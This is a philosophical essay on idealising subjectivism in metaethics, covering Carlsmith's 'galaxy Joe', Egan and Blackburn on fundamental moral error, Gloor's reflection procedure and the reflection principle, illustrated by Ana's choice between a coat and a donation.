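Kauppinen's own answer follows Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their uncorrected reactions run into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, broken marriages or garish wallpaper. They learn to discount some reactions and defer to others, and different kinds of trouble call for different corrections. A point of view is ideal for a purpose if adopting it most reliably avoids the relevant trouble. The view of an impartial, informed and sympathetic spectator helps people avoid conflict with each other, that of an experienced and unprejudiced critic helps them avoid boredom, and that of a well-informed adviser helps them avoid damaging their own long-term interests. The critic may therefore endorse admiring a pop star for her inventive clothes while the spectator, knowing how she treats her assistants, does not.

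This reason to idealise doesn't assume any values for the ideal response to detect. It is less clear that it leads to morality as Ana understands it. She and the distant child will never meet, so they won't quarrel if she buys the coat. Kauppinen does require that the moral point of view avoid conflict *robustly*, not just in convenient circumstances, and the child's parents would certainly object if they could. But if someone asks why Ana should care about a conflict that will never happen, the obvious reply is that the child matters, which is the sort of belief we were trying to explain.

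The philosopher Marko Jurjako answers Enoch by comparing value with colour. Even if colours depend on how things look to us, we can still idealise when we say what makes a statement about colour true. For example, a white shirt under a red stage light looks red, but we don't say it has turned red, because we go by how it looks in daylight. Jurjako also denies that ordinary talk about reasons assumes independent values. He thinks it assumes only that people can be wrong about what reasons they have.

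The comparison with colour shows that a property can consist in a response even if only responses in favourable conditions count. But Enoch asked for a reason to favour those conditions, and with colour the reason is probably convenience. We need a stable way to describe shirts, and daylight is common. Not much would go wrong if people had settled on candlelight, but a great deal could if we chose the conditions for judging Ana's coat by convenience.

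In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) criticises the idealised account of reasons in Jurjako's 2024 book, arguing that a simpler subjectivism can answer the question that led Jurjako to idealise. That would make the idealised agent unnecessary. Reitsma also thinks realists have good grounds for saying that Jurjako doesn't address the experiences that make realism attractive, such as when values seem to call out to us and demand that we live up to them. When a tired father feels that his small daughter's needs make a claim on him, he seems to assume more than that he could be mistaken about his reasons, which is a problem for Jurjako's claim about ordinary talk.

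Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how different its roles can be. He thinks subjectivism's central idea does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. His conditions on beliefs about one's own good suggest one way to distinguish finding out what someone values from giving her new values. Suppose someone believes that being a philosopher is good for her. We are finding out what she values if we ask whether that belief is coherent and whether it is really about philosophy and not fame, but we may be giving her new values if we give her a thousand experiences she has never had. A theory on which a person's own valuing makes things good for her has an obvious reason to include the coherence test and much less reason to include the thousand experiences. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since a first taste of pineapple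 produces a new desire, yet most of us would say it showed the person something about himself.

### Galaxy Joe

Even with a good reason to idealise, someone has to choose how. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary robot whose goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is written in one place in its program. We could increase the robot's knowledge and check that its goal stayed the same, but we could also just read the goal, so we wouldn't need to idealise the robot to learn what it valued. A person's values aren't written in one place. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and the idealisation has to derive something definite from them. We can't require it to leave the person's values unchanged, because on this account its result defines those values.

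This matters more because the ideal self would not be recognisable. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, in which intricate light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. He warns that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity".

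Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that Joe can't see, or whether the process has turned a human into an alien. The definition implies that galaxy Joe is right if he came out of the right process, so it needs an account of what makes a process the right one. Carlsmith considers whether we can specify that process independently of the agent's attitudes, by the agent's current attitudes, or by the attitudes the agent would have after idealisation.

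### A procedure chosen without consulting the agent

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, because someone who has all the facts has nothing left to discover. Full information would also clearly help someone who takes his new puppy to the park to make it happy, not knowing that the puppy is an unconscious robot.

But most of the mistakes that idealisers want to correct aren't like this. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays a little each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers. She could know everything about the three cities, and how much money she is losing, without learning which preference to drop. If we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we have now, as many subjectivists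 believe, it is hard to see how we could do so from the remaining facts.

Carlsmith asks why the success of simple theories in physics should lead us to expect simple principles to do well in ethics. Simplicity is a virtue in physics, if it is one, because the truth there is often simple, and on an idealised-preference account there is no independent moral truth for simple principles to match. Standards borrowed from fields where we can check our answers may therefore not settle how much Ana should care about simplicity when she revises her three judgements.

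He also doubts that the wishes of an all-knowing being have authority over the creature it came from. If your dog were old and ill, you wouldn't decide whether to have it put down by asking what it would want if it knew everything. Human beings may be different, because they at least want to understand their situation, but that reason depends on their attitudes.

Information can also fail to settle a person's values because the order in which she learns things affects what she makes of them. Carlsmith gives the everyday example of a man who happens to meet a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca, finds new friends, and ends up with values he wouldn't otherwise have had. The effects of such accidents needn't cancel out, even once he has learnt everything.

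Suppose we measure Ana's concern for distant children on a scale from 0 to 1. Her concern starts at 0.5, and she will give her money away if her concern ends above 0.5. Visiting the clinic moves it halfway to 1. Reading a clever book about the failures of foreign aid moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | Start | After the first | After the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, then book | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | She buys the coat |
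| Book, then clinic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | She gives the money |

She has learnt the same things either way. Going over them again doesn't settle how concerned she ends up. If she keeps alternating between the clinic and the book, her concern approaches one third after each reading and two thirds after each visit. Her starting point no longer affects the result, but it still matters whether she stops after a reading or a visit.

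These numbers are invented, and a defender could say that a fully informed Ana would consider both lessons together without giving extra weight to the latest. That would remove this particular effect, but the procedure would then need a rule for how much each lesson should count, and she can't get that rule from the clinic or the book.

It would help to be able to tell learning from brainwashing. One suggestion is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speaker who could convince you of anything. But people become attached to their families and home towns in much the same way, and would have loved different ones if they had been born elsewhere. Some influences that do work because of their content are also worrying. Suppose that people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine come to believe that being in it is the highest good, and that you would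 too. If we already knew what you valued, we could say whether the machine had addicted you or shown you something, but the idealisation procedure was supposed to determine what you value.

### A procedure chosen by the agent as she is

A subjectivist might naturally let the agent choose the procedure. On this view, informed Ana should be calm and imaginative because that is when Ana trusts herself most. Yudkowsky's condition that we be more the people we wished we were works partly in this way.

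However, Ana may be as torn about the procedure as she is about the coat. Telling her to use the best procedure doesn't help, because she can't decide which one is best. A committee that disagrees about voting rules would have the same problem if told to vote under the best rule. Carlsmith suspects that people imagine they are already following a plan for working out their values, and that idealisation only has to complete it. But most people have no explicit plan, and the one they would design if asked might depend on arbitrary things such as the weather or what they had for breakfast.

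Giving attitudes about procedure this much power also needs a defence. Suppose Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. If the procedure removes the desire because of that wish, we need a reason why an attitude about her desires outranks an attitude about her colleague. Consistency raises the same problem. Most people would agree that their values ought to be consistent, but they would agree at least as firmly that nobody should torture their families. It is not obvious why the first conviction should shape the procedure while the second counts only if the procedure endorses it.

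The main difficulty is that if Ana's present attitude makes a procedure the right one, she can't be wrong about the procedure. Suppose she endorses a way of balancing principles and judgements, and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about her sister. Surely she could treat this as evidence that the procedure is flawed. On this view, she could drop it and adopt another, but she wouldn't be correcting a mistake. Nor would someone be mistaken to endorse a procedure that fixes his opinions early and keeps out any further information.

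Rosati, as Sobel describes her view, offers a more careful version, which appeals to the idealised conditions that we find authoritative at least when we are sober and aware. Another comes from a defender of extrapolated volition, who would start with improvements that nearly everybody endorses, such as getting enough sleep, move slowly to more doubtful ones, and perhaps keep a copy of the earlier self with the power to veto changes. This would be excellent advice for someone about to alter her own mind. As a definition of her values, it still makes the earlier self's standards final on some points, because the copy could veto an improvement that it isn't able to appreciate.

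### A procedure that approves itself

To let Ana be wrong about the procedure, we might use the one she would choose if she were idealised. But then we have to say how she is idealised when she makes this choice, and answering "in the way she would choose if idealised" is circular.

We could try to break the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting person would endorse. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". If someone brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to make paperclips. A year in a monastery and a year selling luxury goods might each leave Ana glad of that year and thinking the other would have been a waste. The test excludes only procedures that the resulting person would regret, so it still leaves us with many different answers.

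Another possibility is to check each step. We might define what is good for Ana as what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies had approved every step. Carlsmith always wants to ask why it isn't a hundred copies or a billion years, and whether anyone has checked the checkers. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The checking has to stop somewhere to give a result, so there will always be a step that nobody has checked.

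### Moral opinion in the choice of conditions

Making R a desire was meant to keep moral belief out of the definition, but moral belief can still enter through the conditions in I, because people may choose those conditions for moral reasons. Firth, for example, arrived at his observer's traits by asking why we distrust certain moral opinions.

Suppose we require informed Ana to be empathetic, on the grounds that empathy is a good trait. We then have to say what the belief that empathy is good is about. If it is about what an empathetic Ana would want, we have another procedure that supports itself, since empathetic people tend to favour empathy. If it is about something else, the account doesn't explain the content of at least one moral belief. And if our reason is only that the actual Ana likes empathy, we are back to a procedure that she can't be wrong about.

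Sobel's reason for idealising justifies giving the ideal self empathy if empathy means knowing what other people feel, because that knowledge is part of full information. But Caligula has this kind of empathy and enjoys it. To differ from him, the ideal self would also have to care about what others feel, and accuracy alone doesn't require this concern.

Freedom from bias raises the same question. Bias is a departure from some standard, as when a watch runs ahead of the correct time. Suppose a man would save his own daughter before two strangers. Firth's observer wouldn't share this preference, because he has no desires that favour particular people. Psychologists could tell us where the preference comes from and how strong it is, but whether it is a bias that an ideal self should lose or what a loving father ought to feel looks like a moral question.

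Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about metaethics online, raises a similar question about status. He observes that people use morality partly to cooperate, partly to attack rivals and partly to win admiration, and asks whether the ideal self should live in a world where people still use it in these ways. Carlsmith usually imagines a ghostly version of himself that stands outside society, sees everyone's life clearly, and gradually loses its special interest in Carlsmith's own life. Dai replies that he sees no reason to idealise himself like that unless there is some fact that he ought to. Both men could be fully informed and still disagree about which idealisation to use.

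An account can avoid all this by using only conditions that we can defend on non-moral grounds. But it may then provide no basis for criticising Caligula, and no answer if Ana wants to know whether she ought to care more than she does.

### Convergence and tolerance

The choice of procedure wouldn't matter if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Perhaps people who reflect for long enough, in whatever order, reach much the same values. Carlsmith treats this as a hope that could turn out to be true, which seems fair, since nobody has carried out even one of these procedures. But the swing in Ana's concern shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, even when the procedure is simple and she repeats it for ever.

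Some people think we should act on the hope of convergence anyway. They argue that if the procedures converge, someone who sticks to her present convictions may miss the answer. If they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so she has nothing to lose by trusting a procedure. A reader of Carlsmith's argument replied that only people whose values are still mostly unformed have nothing to lose. Ana is certain that she must save the child in the pond. If the procedures don't converge, the one she trusts could replace that conviction with another that has no special claim on her, which would be a serious loss by her present values.

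We could also tolerate some indeterminacy, as we do with the word "tall". Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so devoting himself to either would be a mistake, even if those selves disagreed about much else.

We should expect gaps in a definition of what Ana values, since people's values probably are unsettled in places. Gaps are harder to accept in an account of what she may do. If ideal Anas disagree about the coat, this account would leave unsettled both whether the coat is wrong and whether it is permissible, so she couldn't conclude that it is permissible just because nothing forbids it.

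### Values that someone has to choose

Carlsmith concludes that people must create some of their values by choosing, because no fact about their ideal selves settles everything. A friend of his was upset to think that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. Even if he would become a Voldemort in conditions he had thought ideal, he still has to decide how to respond to that fact. On this view, we have many possible ideal selves and can consult them as advisers without having to obey any of them.

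This deals with the case of galaxy Joe rather well, because Joe can listen to galaxy Joe and still choose the puppies. But if Joe is free to decline what his ideal self wants, then the ideal self's response isn't what makes things valuable for Joe, and the original definition no longer holds in general. Carlsmith more or less accepts this, and says that the view should be closer to existentialism than its defenders sometimes admit.

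He recognises that such choices may look arbitrary, and doesn't claim to have a full answer. He points out that, unlike a choice between two identical tins on a shelf, they don't leave the person indifferent. He also calls them, in a sense, infallible. One commenter thought this was the wrong word, since it would be odd to call your taste in food infallible when "correct" doesn't apply to it. That seems right, and it limits which choices the view can explain. The view suits the student choosing between medicine and the violin, who may well feel that she is deciding what sort of person to be. But Ana will feel that she is trying to get something right about the coat. She thinks before deciding, mostly about the child, and she would have nothing to think about if her decision would make either answer true.

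### Idealisation as a placeholder

Wei Dai suggests that idealising subjectivism may be only an interim theory, to use until we understand morality better. He compares it with the view that you should believe whatever an idealised version of you would believe about mathematics and science. We now have more direct and less circular philosophies of those subjects, but that view might have been a decent stopgap when people were more confused about them.

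Carlsmith once reasoned along similar lines that following your idealised attitudes seems safe whichever theory is true. If there are independent values and reflection reliably finds them, following your idealised attitudes will lead you to them. If there are independent values that reflection may miss, reflection is still the best you can do. And if idealised attitudes constitute value, you can't do better than follow them. He has become less confident of this, because the policy depends on "follow your idealised attitudes" being a definite instruction, and his own three options give reason to think it isn't. He also notes that one could use a similar argument to adopt realism as the interim theory.

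Dai's suggestion has an advantage that neither of them mentions. If idealisation is a stopgap way of finding out what is good, we can give Enoch the ordinary reason for it, the same one we have for changing a watch battery. Moore's regress doesn't arise either, because nobody is saying that Ana's belief about the coat is a belief about her ideal self. But this advantage depends on idealisation being a method rather than a definition, so it doesn't help someone who wants ideal attitudes to constitute value. Dai's suggestion also leaves open what Ana's belief is about. Realists have not explained how we could know about independent values, and Carlsmith considers this a strong reason to doubt that there are any. Dai considers it weak evidence, because humans may not have been clever enough to find the explanation yet.

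## Whether such beliefs leave room for error, disagreement and doubt

A defender might reject Dai's suggestion and insist that when Ana wonders whether she may buy the coat, she is wondering about her ideal self. The defender can avoid Moore's regress by treating the ideal self's attitude as a desire, or as a state identified by its role. Ana's belief then has content, but we can still ask whether it behaves like a moral belief. People contradict each other's moral beliefs, discover that their own were mistaken, hold them with more or less confidence, and usually reach them by thinking about the act.

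### What Ana and Ben disagree about

Ana's friend Ben thinks she has to give the money away. If each of them is only reporting an attitude, it is hard to see what they disagree about. Moore raised this objection to the view that someone who calls an act right means only that he has a certain feeling towards it. If one man says "I like sugar" and another says "I don't like sugar", neither denies what the other says. On the view Moore attacks, the same is true of "this is right" and "no, it isn't". No two people could then ever differ about whether an act is right, but Moore thinks they plainly sometimes do.

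Philosophers often call this view subjectivism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains, a subjectivist in this sense holds that moral judgements *report* the speaker's attitudes, which is different from *expressing* them. ("I am in pain" reports a pain, and "ouch" expresses one.)

Idealisation alone doesn't answer Moore's objection about disagreement. If one person says "I would like sugar if I tasted it carefully" and another says "I wouldn't", both can be right, just as they can if one says "I like sugar" and the other says "I don't". Similarly, if Ana means that informed Ana would be content for her to buy the coat, and Ben means that informed Ben would want her to give instead, they may both be right.

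Ana may not even be able to disagree with her past self. Moore points out that a person's feelings about the same act can change, and that on the view he attacks, the act was then right earlier and is wrong now. Suppose that on Monday Ana approves of buying the coat, and by Friday she disapproves. If we build her ideal self from whatever attitudes she has at the time, Monday's ideal self and Friday's may want different things. If they do, she was right on both days, and on Friday she can't say she was wrong on Monday.

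If all ideal selves wanted the same things, that would help to explain moral disagreement, but not fully. Suppose Ana says her train leaves at nine and Ben says his leaves at ten, and neither knows that they are booked on the same train. One of them must be wrong, but they haven't contradicted each other, and they have nothing to argue about until they learn that they share a train. But Ana and Ben argue about the money without waiting for proof that all ideal selves want the same things.

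The repair that works is to treat a moral belief as a belief about everyone's ideal self. On Michael Smith's 1994 account, Ben claims that every fully rational self would want Ana to give the money, and Ana denies it. They contradict each other whether or not fully rational selves would converge in what they want. But if those selves wouldn't converge, Ana is automatically right, and so is anyone who denies that an act is required or wrong, including Caligula when he defends torture. Disagreement therefore needs only a shared subject, but claims like Ben's can be true only if there is convergence, and Smith has given up his original argument for it.

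Firth's ideal observer also gives Ana and Ben a shared subject, provided they have the same observer in mind. If Ben thinks an ideal observer would have no special concern for his own family and Ana thinks he would, they may be talking about different observers.

Another of Moore's objections bears on any view that defines rightness by a shared judge's approval. He considers the view that calling an act right means that one's society generally approves of it. This view lets two members of the same society disagree, but Moore replies that a man may think an act right while knowing that his society doesn't approve. Similarly, Ben might be sure that Firth's observer would approve of a father who let his daughter drown to save two strangers, and still think the father had done wrong. Firth could answer that Ben has misjudged the observer. Perhaps he has, but his thought seems to make sense even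 if he hasn't.

### Whether an ideal verdict could be wrong

Moore also points out that if "right" reports a present feeling, then whenever a man really has the feeling, his judgement is true and the act is right. Moore allows that someone may think he has a feeling when he hasn't. But this would be the only way to be wrong about right and wrong, so people who always know what they feel would never be wrong about it.

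Idealisation does much better here, because Ana may know that she approves of buying the coat even though an informed Ana wouldn't. The remaining problem is that her reflection, even if carried out as well as she could wish, might leave her with a false moral belief.

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan argued that Simon Blackburn's theory can't make sense of this kind of error. Blackburn is an *expressivist*, which means he thinks moral judgements express attitudes that motivate people, such as approval, and don't describe moral facts. He also defends *quasi-realism*, the project of showing that an expressivist is still entitled to talk of moral truth, belief and error in the ordinary way.

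An expressivist can explain talk of moral truth more easily than doubt about one's own moral beliefs. She can say that "it is true that eating meat is wrong" is just another way of saying that eating meat is wrong. But Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that this only lets people restate opinions they already hold. It doesn't explain how someone who thinks eating meat is wrong can wonder whether she is mistaken.

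Blackburn explains such doubts by the qualities people admire in a judge, which for him are information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he worries that he is mistaken, he worries that he would give up his opinion if he were better in these respects. Improved judgement has a role here similar to that of an ideal self, though Blackburn isn't defining rightness by it.

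Egan calls a belief *stable* if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead him to abandon it. With that definition, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. On Blackburn's account, to worry that my moral belief is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
2. If I think my belief is stable, I think that no improvement would do this.
3. So I can't coherently think that a belief of mine is stable and might be mistaken.
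4. But I can think this of someone else's belief, because I needn't share the standards he started from.
5. So other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality, and I have a guarantee that I can't be.

If Ana accepts Blackburn's account, she can say that Caligula's approval of torture is a mistake even though it would survive everything he would call an improvement. She can't say the same about her own belief that she must save the child in the pond. Ridge (2015) adds in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that anyone else who accepts the account will correctly infer that he too has a guarantee against this kind of mistake. So the theory seems to make each of its supporters smug in just the way Blackburn wanted to avoid.

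Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument uses "improving change" to mean both a change that really is an improvement and a change that the believer would *regard* as one. Egan defines stability in terms of the second. Ana can therefore think that her belief would survive every change she would welcome, and still worry that it wouldn't survive some change that really would improve her. For example, she might admire toughness and refuse to become more tender-hearted, even if that would improve her.

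Ridge thinks this reply is sound but incomplete. Quasi-realists promise to explain what state of mind someone is in when she says "I might be mistaken", but Blackburn only hints at an explanation. Ridge sees nothing odd in someone saying that she has excellent evidence for a belief and doubts that anything will overturn it, but that she might still be mistaken.

Ridge also shows that Egan's talk of a "course" of improvements has several meanings. Suppose Ana now trusts sympathy above everything, but would regard taking a statistics class as an improvement. The class would teach her to distrust vivid feelings, and she would then welcome a further change that made her stop caring about the child in the pond. By her present standards, that second change isn't an improvement. So her belief about the pond would survive any series of changes that she would *now* approve of, but not every series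 in which she approves of each change when it comes. Ridge prefers to define stability by the standards Ana would have at each stage, because she has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense. According to Ridge, Egan's argument goes wrong by confusing what an improvement *would* do with what it *could* do.

Lenman and Gamester also try to remove the smugness. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats it as a vice that people show in moral conversation, and argues that a quasi-realist can extend to others the same humility that he expects from them. This addresses how people treat each other, but Ana could be perfectly humble towards her opponents and still have the guarantee in step 5. Gamester goes further and holds that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which of them is correct. Ana's reasonable opponents are then no more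 open to fundamental error than she is. However, she also can't say that they are mistaken, and Caligula is wrong only if something makes his outlook unreasonable.

Egan's argument applies differently to definitions that appeal to ideal selves, and the outcome depends on whose ideal self the definition mentions. Suppose the speaker, Ana, asks whether a verdict someone would reach in ideal conditions could still be wrong.

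| Whose ideal attitudes make an act wrong | Could Ana's ideal verdict be wrong? | Could Caligula's? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own, for that person | No | No |
| The speaker's | No | Yes |
| Those of every possible ideal self | Yes, if another ideal self dissents | Yes, if another ideal self dissents |

The asymmetry appears only where the speaker's attitudes set the standard for everybody, as they do in Yudkowsky's account of "right" and in Lewis's when "we" covers only people like the speaker. Letting each person's ideal self judge that person's own acts avoids smugness, but Ana then has to accept the verdict of Caligula's ideal self on Caligula's acts. If the definition requires every ideal self to agree, Ana and Caligula are equally fallible, but the definition again depends on convergence.

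Blackburn's reply helps these defenders less than it helps him. When Ana worries that an improvement she would reject might be a real one, Blackburn can say that she is expressing another attitude. But a defender who defines rightness by ideal conditions has to say what makes those conditions the right ones, and the accounts Carlsmith considered couldn't do this without treating some mistake as impossible or becoming circular.

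None of these definitions allows for a mistake that every ideal self would make. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, accepts this because he says he doesn't understand what it would mean for a moral claim to be true if all of us could be wrong about it even in ideal conditions. Realists typically reply that whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether people would believe it. Assuming either view here seems to beg the question, but ordinary doubt at least supports the realists' view, because someone can wonder whether everybody has a blind spot without first asking whether ideal conditions would remove it.

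### Doubt about one's idealised values

On Gloor's account, even if no moral facts hold independently of the speaker, a person who is unsure about morality can be unsure of her *idealised values*, meaning what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed". We specify these values by describing a *reflection procedure*, which consists of an environment and a strategy for using it.

Gloor's example of an environment is a comfortable house where a person has unlimited time and an artificial adviser that knows every school of philosophy. She can hold simulated conversations with historical figures, and run simulations to find out what she would value if she had read the same authors in a different order or grown up in a richer or poorer family. She chooses her own strategy, but at the end she has to write down her values precisely. With an *open-minded* strategy, she favours no view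 at the start and tries to learn as much as possible. With a *conservative* one, she protects some of her opinions from change, and Gloor calls these convictions.

This account explains much of Ana's doubt about the coat. She can be unsure because she doesn't know what she would conclude in the house by the lake. She can reduce her uncertainty now by reading or by talking to Ben, and whether this is worthwhile depends on what else she could do with the time. The account also explains how she can change her mind and regard the change as an insight, even if there are no independent moral facts.

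The account works best if Ana would reach the same conclusion every time she went through the procedure. Gloor says her idealised values would then be there for her to discover, and he contrasts this with the possibility that different runs would end differently. He thinks the truth lies somewhere in between. Wondering what to value would feel the same in the house, and Ana would still have to make judgement calls, with no guarantee that correct answers would become obvious. An open-minded strategy also has to become more conservative eventually, or she would never write anything down, and nothing determines when it should.

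Suppose that in 60 out of 100 runs Ana would conclude that she must give the money, and in the other 40 that she may buy the coat. She can be uncertain about these numbers and, if she is about to enter the house, about which conclusion she will reach. But once the forecaster has told her the numbers, she has nothing left to learn about her idealised values. It would be a mistake for her to be 60 per cent confident that they require giving, because no hidden fact makes one group of runs the real ones. She may still be just as unsure as before whether she has to give the money.

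Gloor calls what remains indecision. He compares moral theories to mountains. Someone facing a wall of fog doesn't know how many mountains there are, and has good reason to wait until it lifts. Someone who sees several mountains clearly but feels drawn to none in particular is undecided without being ignorant of anything. She might still divide her efforts between several theories, as if each had votes in a parliament, but Gloor says this would be an ad hoc way of coping with indecision and wouldn't reflect uncertainty about the facts. Other people who see the same mountains already have one they want to climb, just as an athlete may decide to train for marathons while knowing that sprinters are fit too.

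That comparison suits someone choosing which good cause to spend her life on, but it suits Ana less well. An athlete who picks the marathon doesn't think that sprinters are mistaken, or that she might be. Ana wants to know whether it would be wrong to buy the coat, not which of two acceptable ideals to adopt. She can still be unsure after she has learnt where every run of the procedure would end.

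Some people say both that we never know whether an act is right, but only think so, and that an act's being right is the same as our thinking it right. Moore points out that these claims conflict, because we can know what we think. If Ana could know what her ideal self thinks and still not know whether the act is right, the same argument would apply to the idealised definition.

### A forecast of what Ana will think

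Suppose a forecaster has studied thousands of people like Ana. When he gives people a 90 per cent chance of reaching a certain opinion after reflection, nine out of ten such people reach it. He tells Ana there is a 90 per cent chance that she will come to think donating is required. Suppose also that this reflection is exactly the process that the definition counts as ideal.

If Ana's belief that donating is required just *is* the belief that she would think so after this reflection, her *credence* (degree of belief) that donating is required should now be 0.9, even if she was fairly sure a minute ago that buying the coat was permissible. Yet she has learnt nothing new about the child, the treatment or the coat, and she hasn't thought of any reason to give the money.

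The number by itself isn't absurd. If a forecaster told Ana that after checking her accounts she would almost certainly put the total at £412, she should be fairly confident that the total is £412, because checking is a good way to find a total. Someone who treats moral reflection as a method can reason in the same way. Let *a* be the chance that Ana's verdict after reflection would be correct, whichever verdict it was. Then her credence that donating is required should be:

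> 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

The first part covers the case in which she correctly comes to think donating is required, and the second covers the case in which she mistakenly comes to think it isn't.

| Chance that her verdict would be correct (*a*) | Credence that donating is required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |

So a reliable forecast should change Ana's belief on either view. If reflection is a method, the size of the change depends on how much she trusts her reflection, which she can investigate separately. If ideal reflection defines what is required, *a* is 1 by definition, and she has nothing further to investigate.

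Carlsmith gives an example in which this looks wrong. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn to your dismay that it would convert you too. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. It might brainwash its readers, or it might show them a more compelling way to live, and after reading it you would certainly say it had done the second. Carlsmith adds that an accurate forecast of this doesn't settle which it is.

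Suppose the forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that Ana would finish the novel thinking that she owes distant children nothing. Very few people would say that she should now be 90 per cent confident that she owes them nothing. She may reasonably decide not to read the book, but a definition that requires full information seems to require her to have read it, along with every other book. A defender of the definition could exclude the novel on the grounds that it changes people's values without teaching them anything, but that is disputed, since its readers think they have learnt something.

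For matters of taste, the forecast has much more authority. If someone who knows Ana's palate says there is a 90 per cent chance she would love pineapple, she should be about 90 per cent confident that pineapple would be a treat for her. It would be odd to reply that she might love it and still be mistaken. The example therefore counts much less against definitions of what a person would enjoy, or perhaps of what is good for her, than against definitions of what she ought to do.

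### When to trust a later opinion

Bas van Fraassen (1984) proposed a general rule, the *reflection principle*, for how a person's present credences should relate to the ones she expects to have. In symbols, for any claim A:

> P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = x) = x

Ana should be 0.9 confident of rain on the supposition that tomorrow she will be 0.9 confident of it. So her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks reflection is 90 per cent likely to leave her with a credence of 0.95 that donating is required, and 10 per cent likely to leave her with 0.2. Her credence now should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

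The principle has well-known exceptions. If Ana is about to take a drug that makes people certain they can fly, she shouldn't be certain now that she will be able to fly in an hour. Forgetting is another exception. Ana knows that she had spaghetti for dinner tonight. A year from now she will have forgotten, and if she eats spaghetti one night in ten, her credence that she had it tonight will be about 0.1, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now.

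The usual repair limits the principle to opinions she expects to reach by gaining evidence and responding to it properly, without losing any evidence she already has. Her later self is then like an expert who knows everything she knows and more. This suits the factual side of her question very well. If she expects to learn that the treatment works, she should already be fairly confident that it does.

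The repair is harder to apply to her moral opinion, because saying what counts as responding properly is as difficult as choosing an idealisation. Her later self's approval can't be the test, since the novel's readers are grateful for it. Formal rules, such as keeping one's credences consistent, don't exclude the novel either, because an egoist can have consistent credences.

Someone who thinks reflection tracks what is right can treat the novel like the drug, as one more exception. But a defender who thinks reflection constitutes what is right can't make exceptions for ideal reflection, since a later opinion can't be unreliable about something it creates. He has to exclude the novel from the procedure in advance, and he can't give the natural reason, that it leads people to false moral beliefs.

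### Predicting one's mind and making it up

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), says that one can find out what one believes either by looking for evidence about oneself or by considering the subject and deciding what to think about it. We normally do the second. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky, not at your past behaviour. But someone may learn from a therapist that she believes her brother has betrayed her, and accept this on good evidence, even if she finds no reason to think he has when she thinks about him. Moran thinks that such a person is estranged from her belief, because she knows it only as a fact about herself.

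The forecast gives Ana knowledge of that kind, which helps her answer "what will I come to think?" To answer "is donating required?", she seems to need to consider the child, the money, and whether distance matters. If her moral belief were only a prediction about herself, the first answer would also settle the second, and she would have no need to make up her mind. She would also have very little to say to Ben. If she told him that donating is required, he would ask why, and "because I am going to think so" wouldn't help him.

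Despite this contrast, Ana can reasonably take the forecast into account, because people sometimes make up their minds by relying on someone who knows better, and her later self may know better. She should probably treat the forecast as a sign that she has missed something, become less sure that the coat is permissible, and ask the forecaster *what* will change her mind. If he says she will realise that she would never accept distance as an excuse if her own child were ill, she can consider that now, and may well find it convincing. If he says that a speaker with a beautiful voice will win her over, she has much less reason to change her view. The chance that she will come to think donating is required is 90 per cent in both cases, so if her moral belief were a forecast of her own opinion, the reason for the change should not affect it.

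A defender could say that only the first process is ideal, so only the first forecast is relevant. That gives the right result here, but they would again need a way to tell learning from brainwashing.

He could also return to the difference between content and truth-maker, and say that Ana's belief isn't a prediction, although a fact about her ideal self makes it true. This explains why people who have never heard of the theory don't consult forecasters about right and wrong, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the theory. A chemist who is 90 per cent confident that a glass contains H2O should be 90 per cent confident that it contains water. Likewise, if Ana is certain that donating is required if and only if her ideal self would think so, and is 90 per cent confident that her ideal self would, she should be 90 per cent confident that it is required, whatever her belief is about. If she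 thinks the forecast leaves the moral question open, she has reason to doubt the theory, or at least to doubt that this ideal self is the right one.
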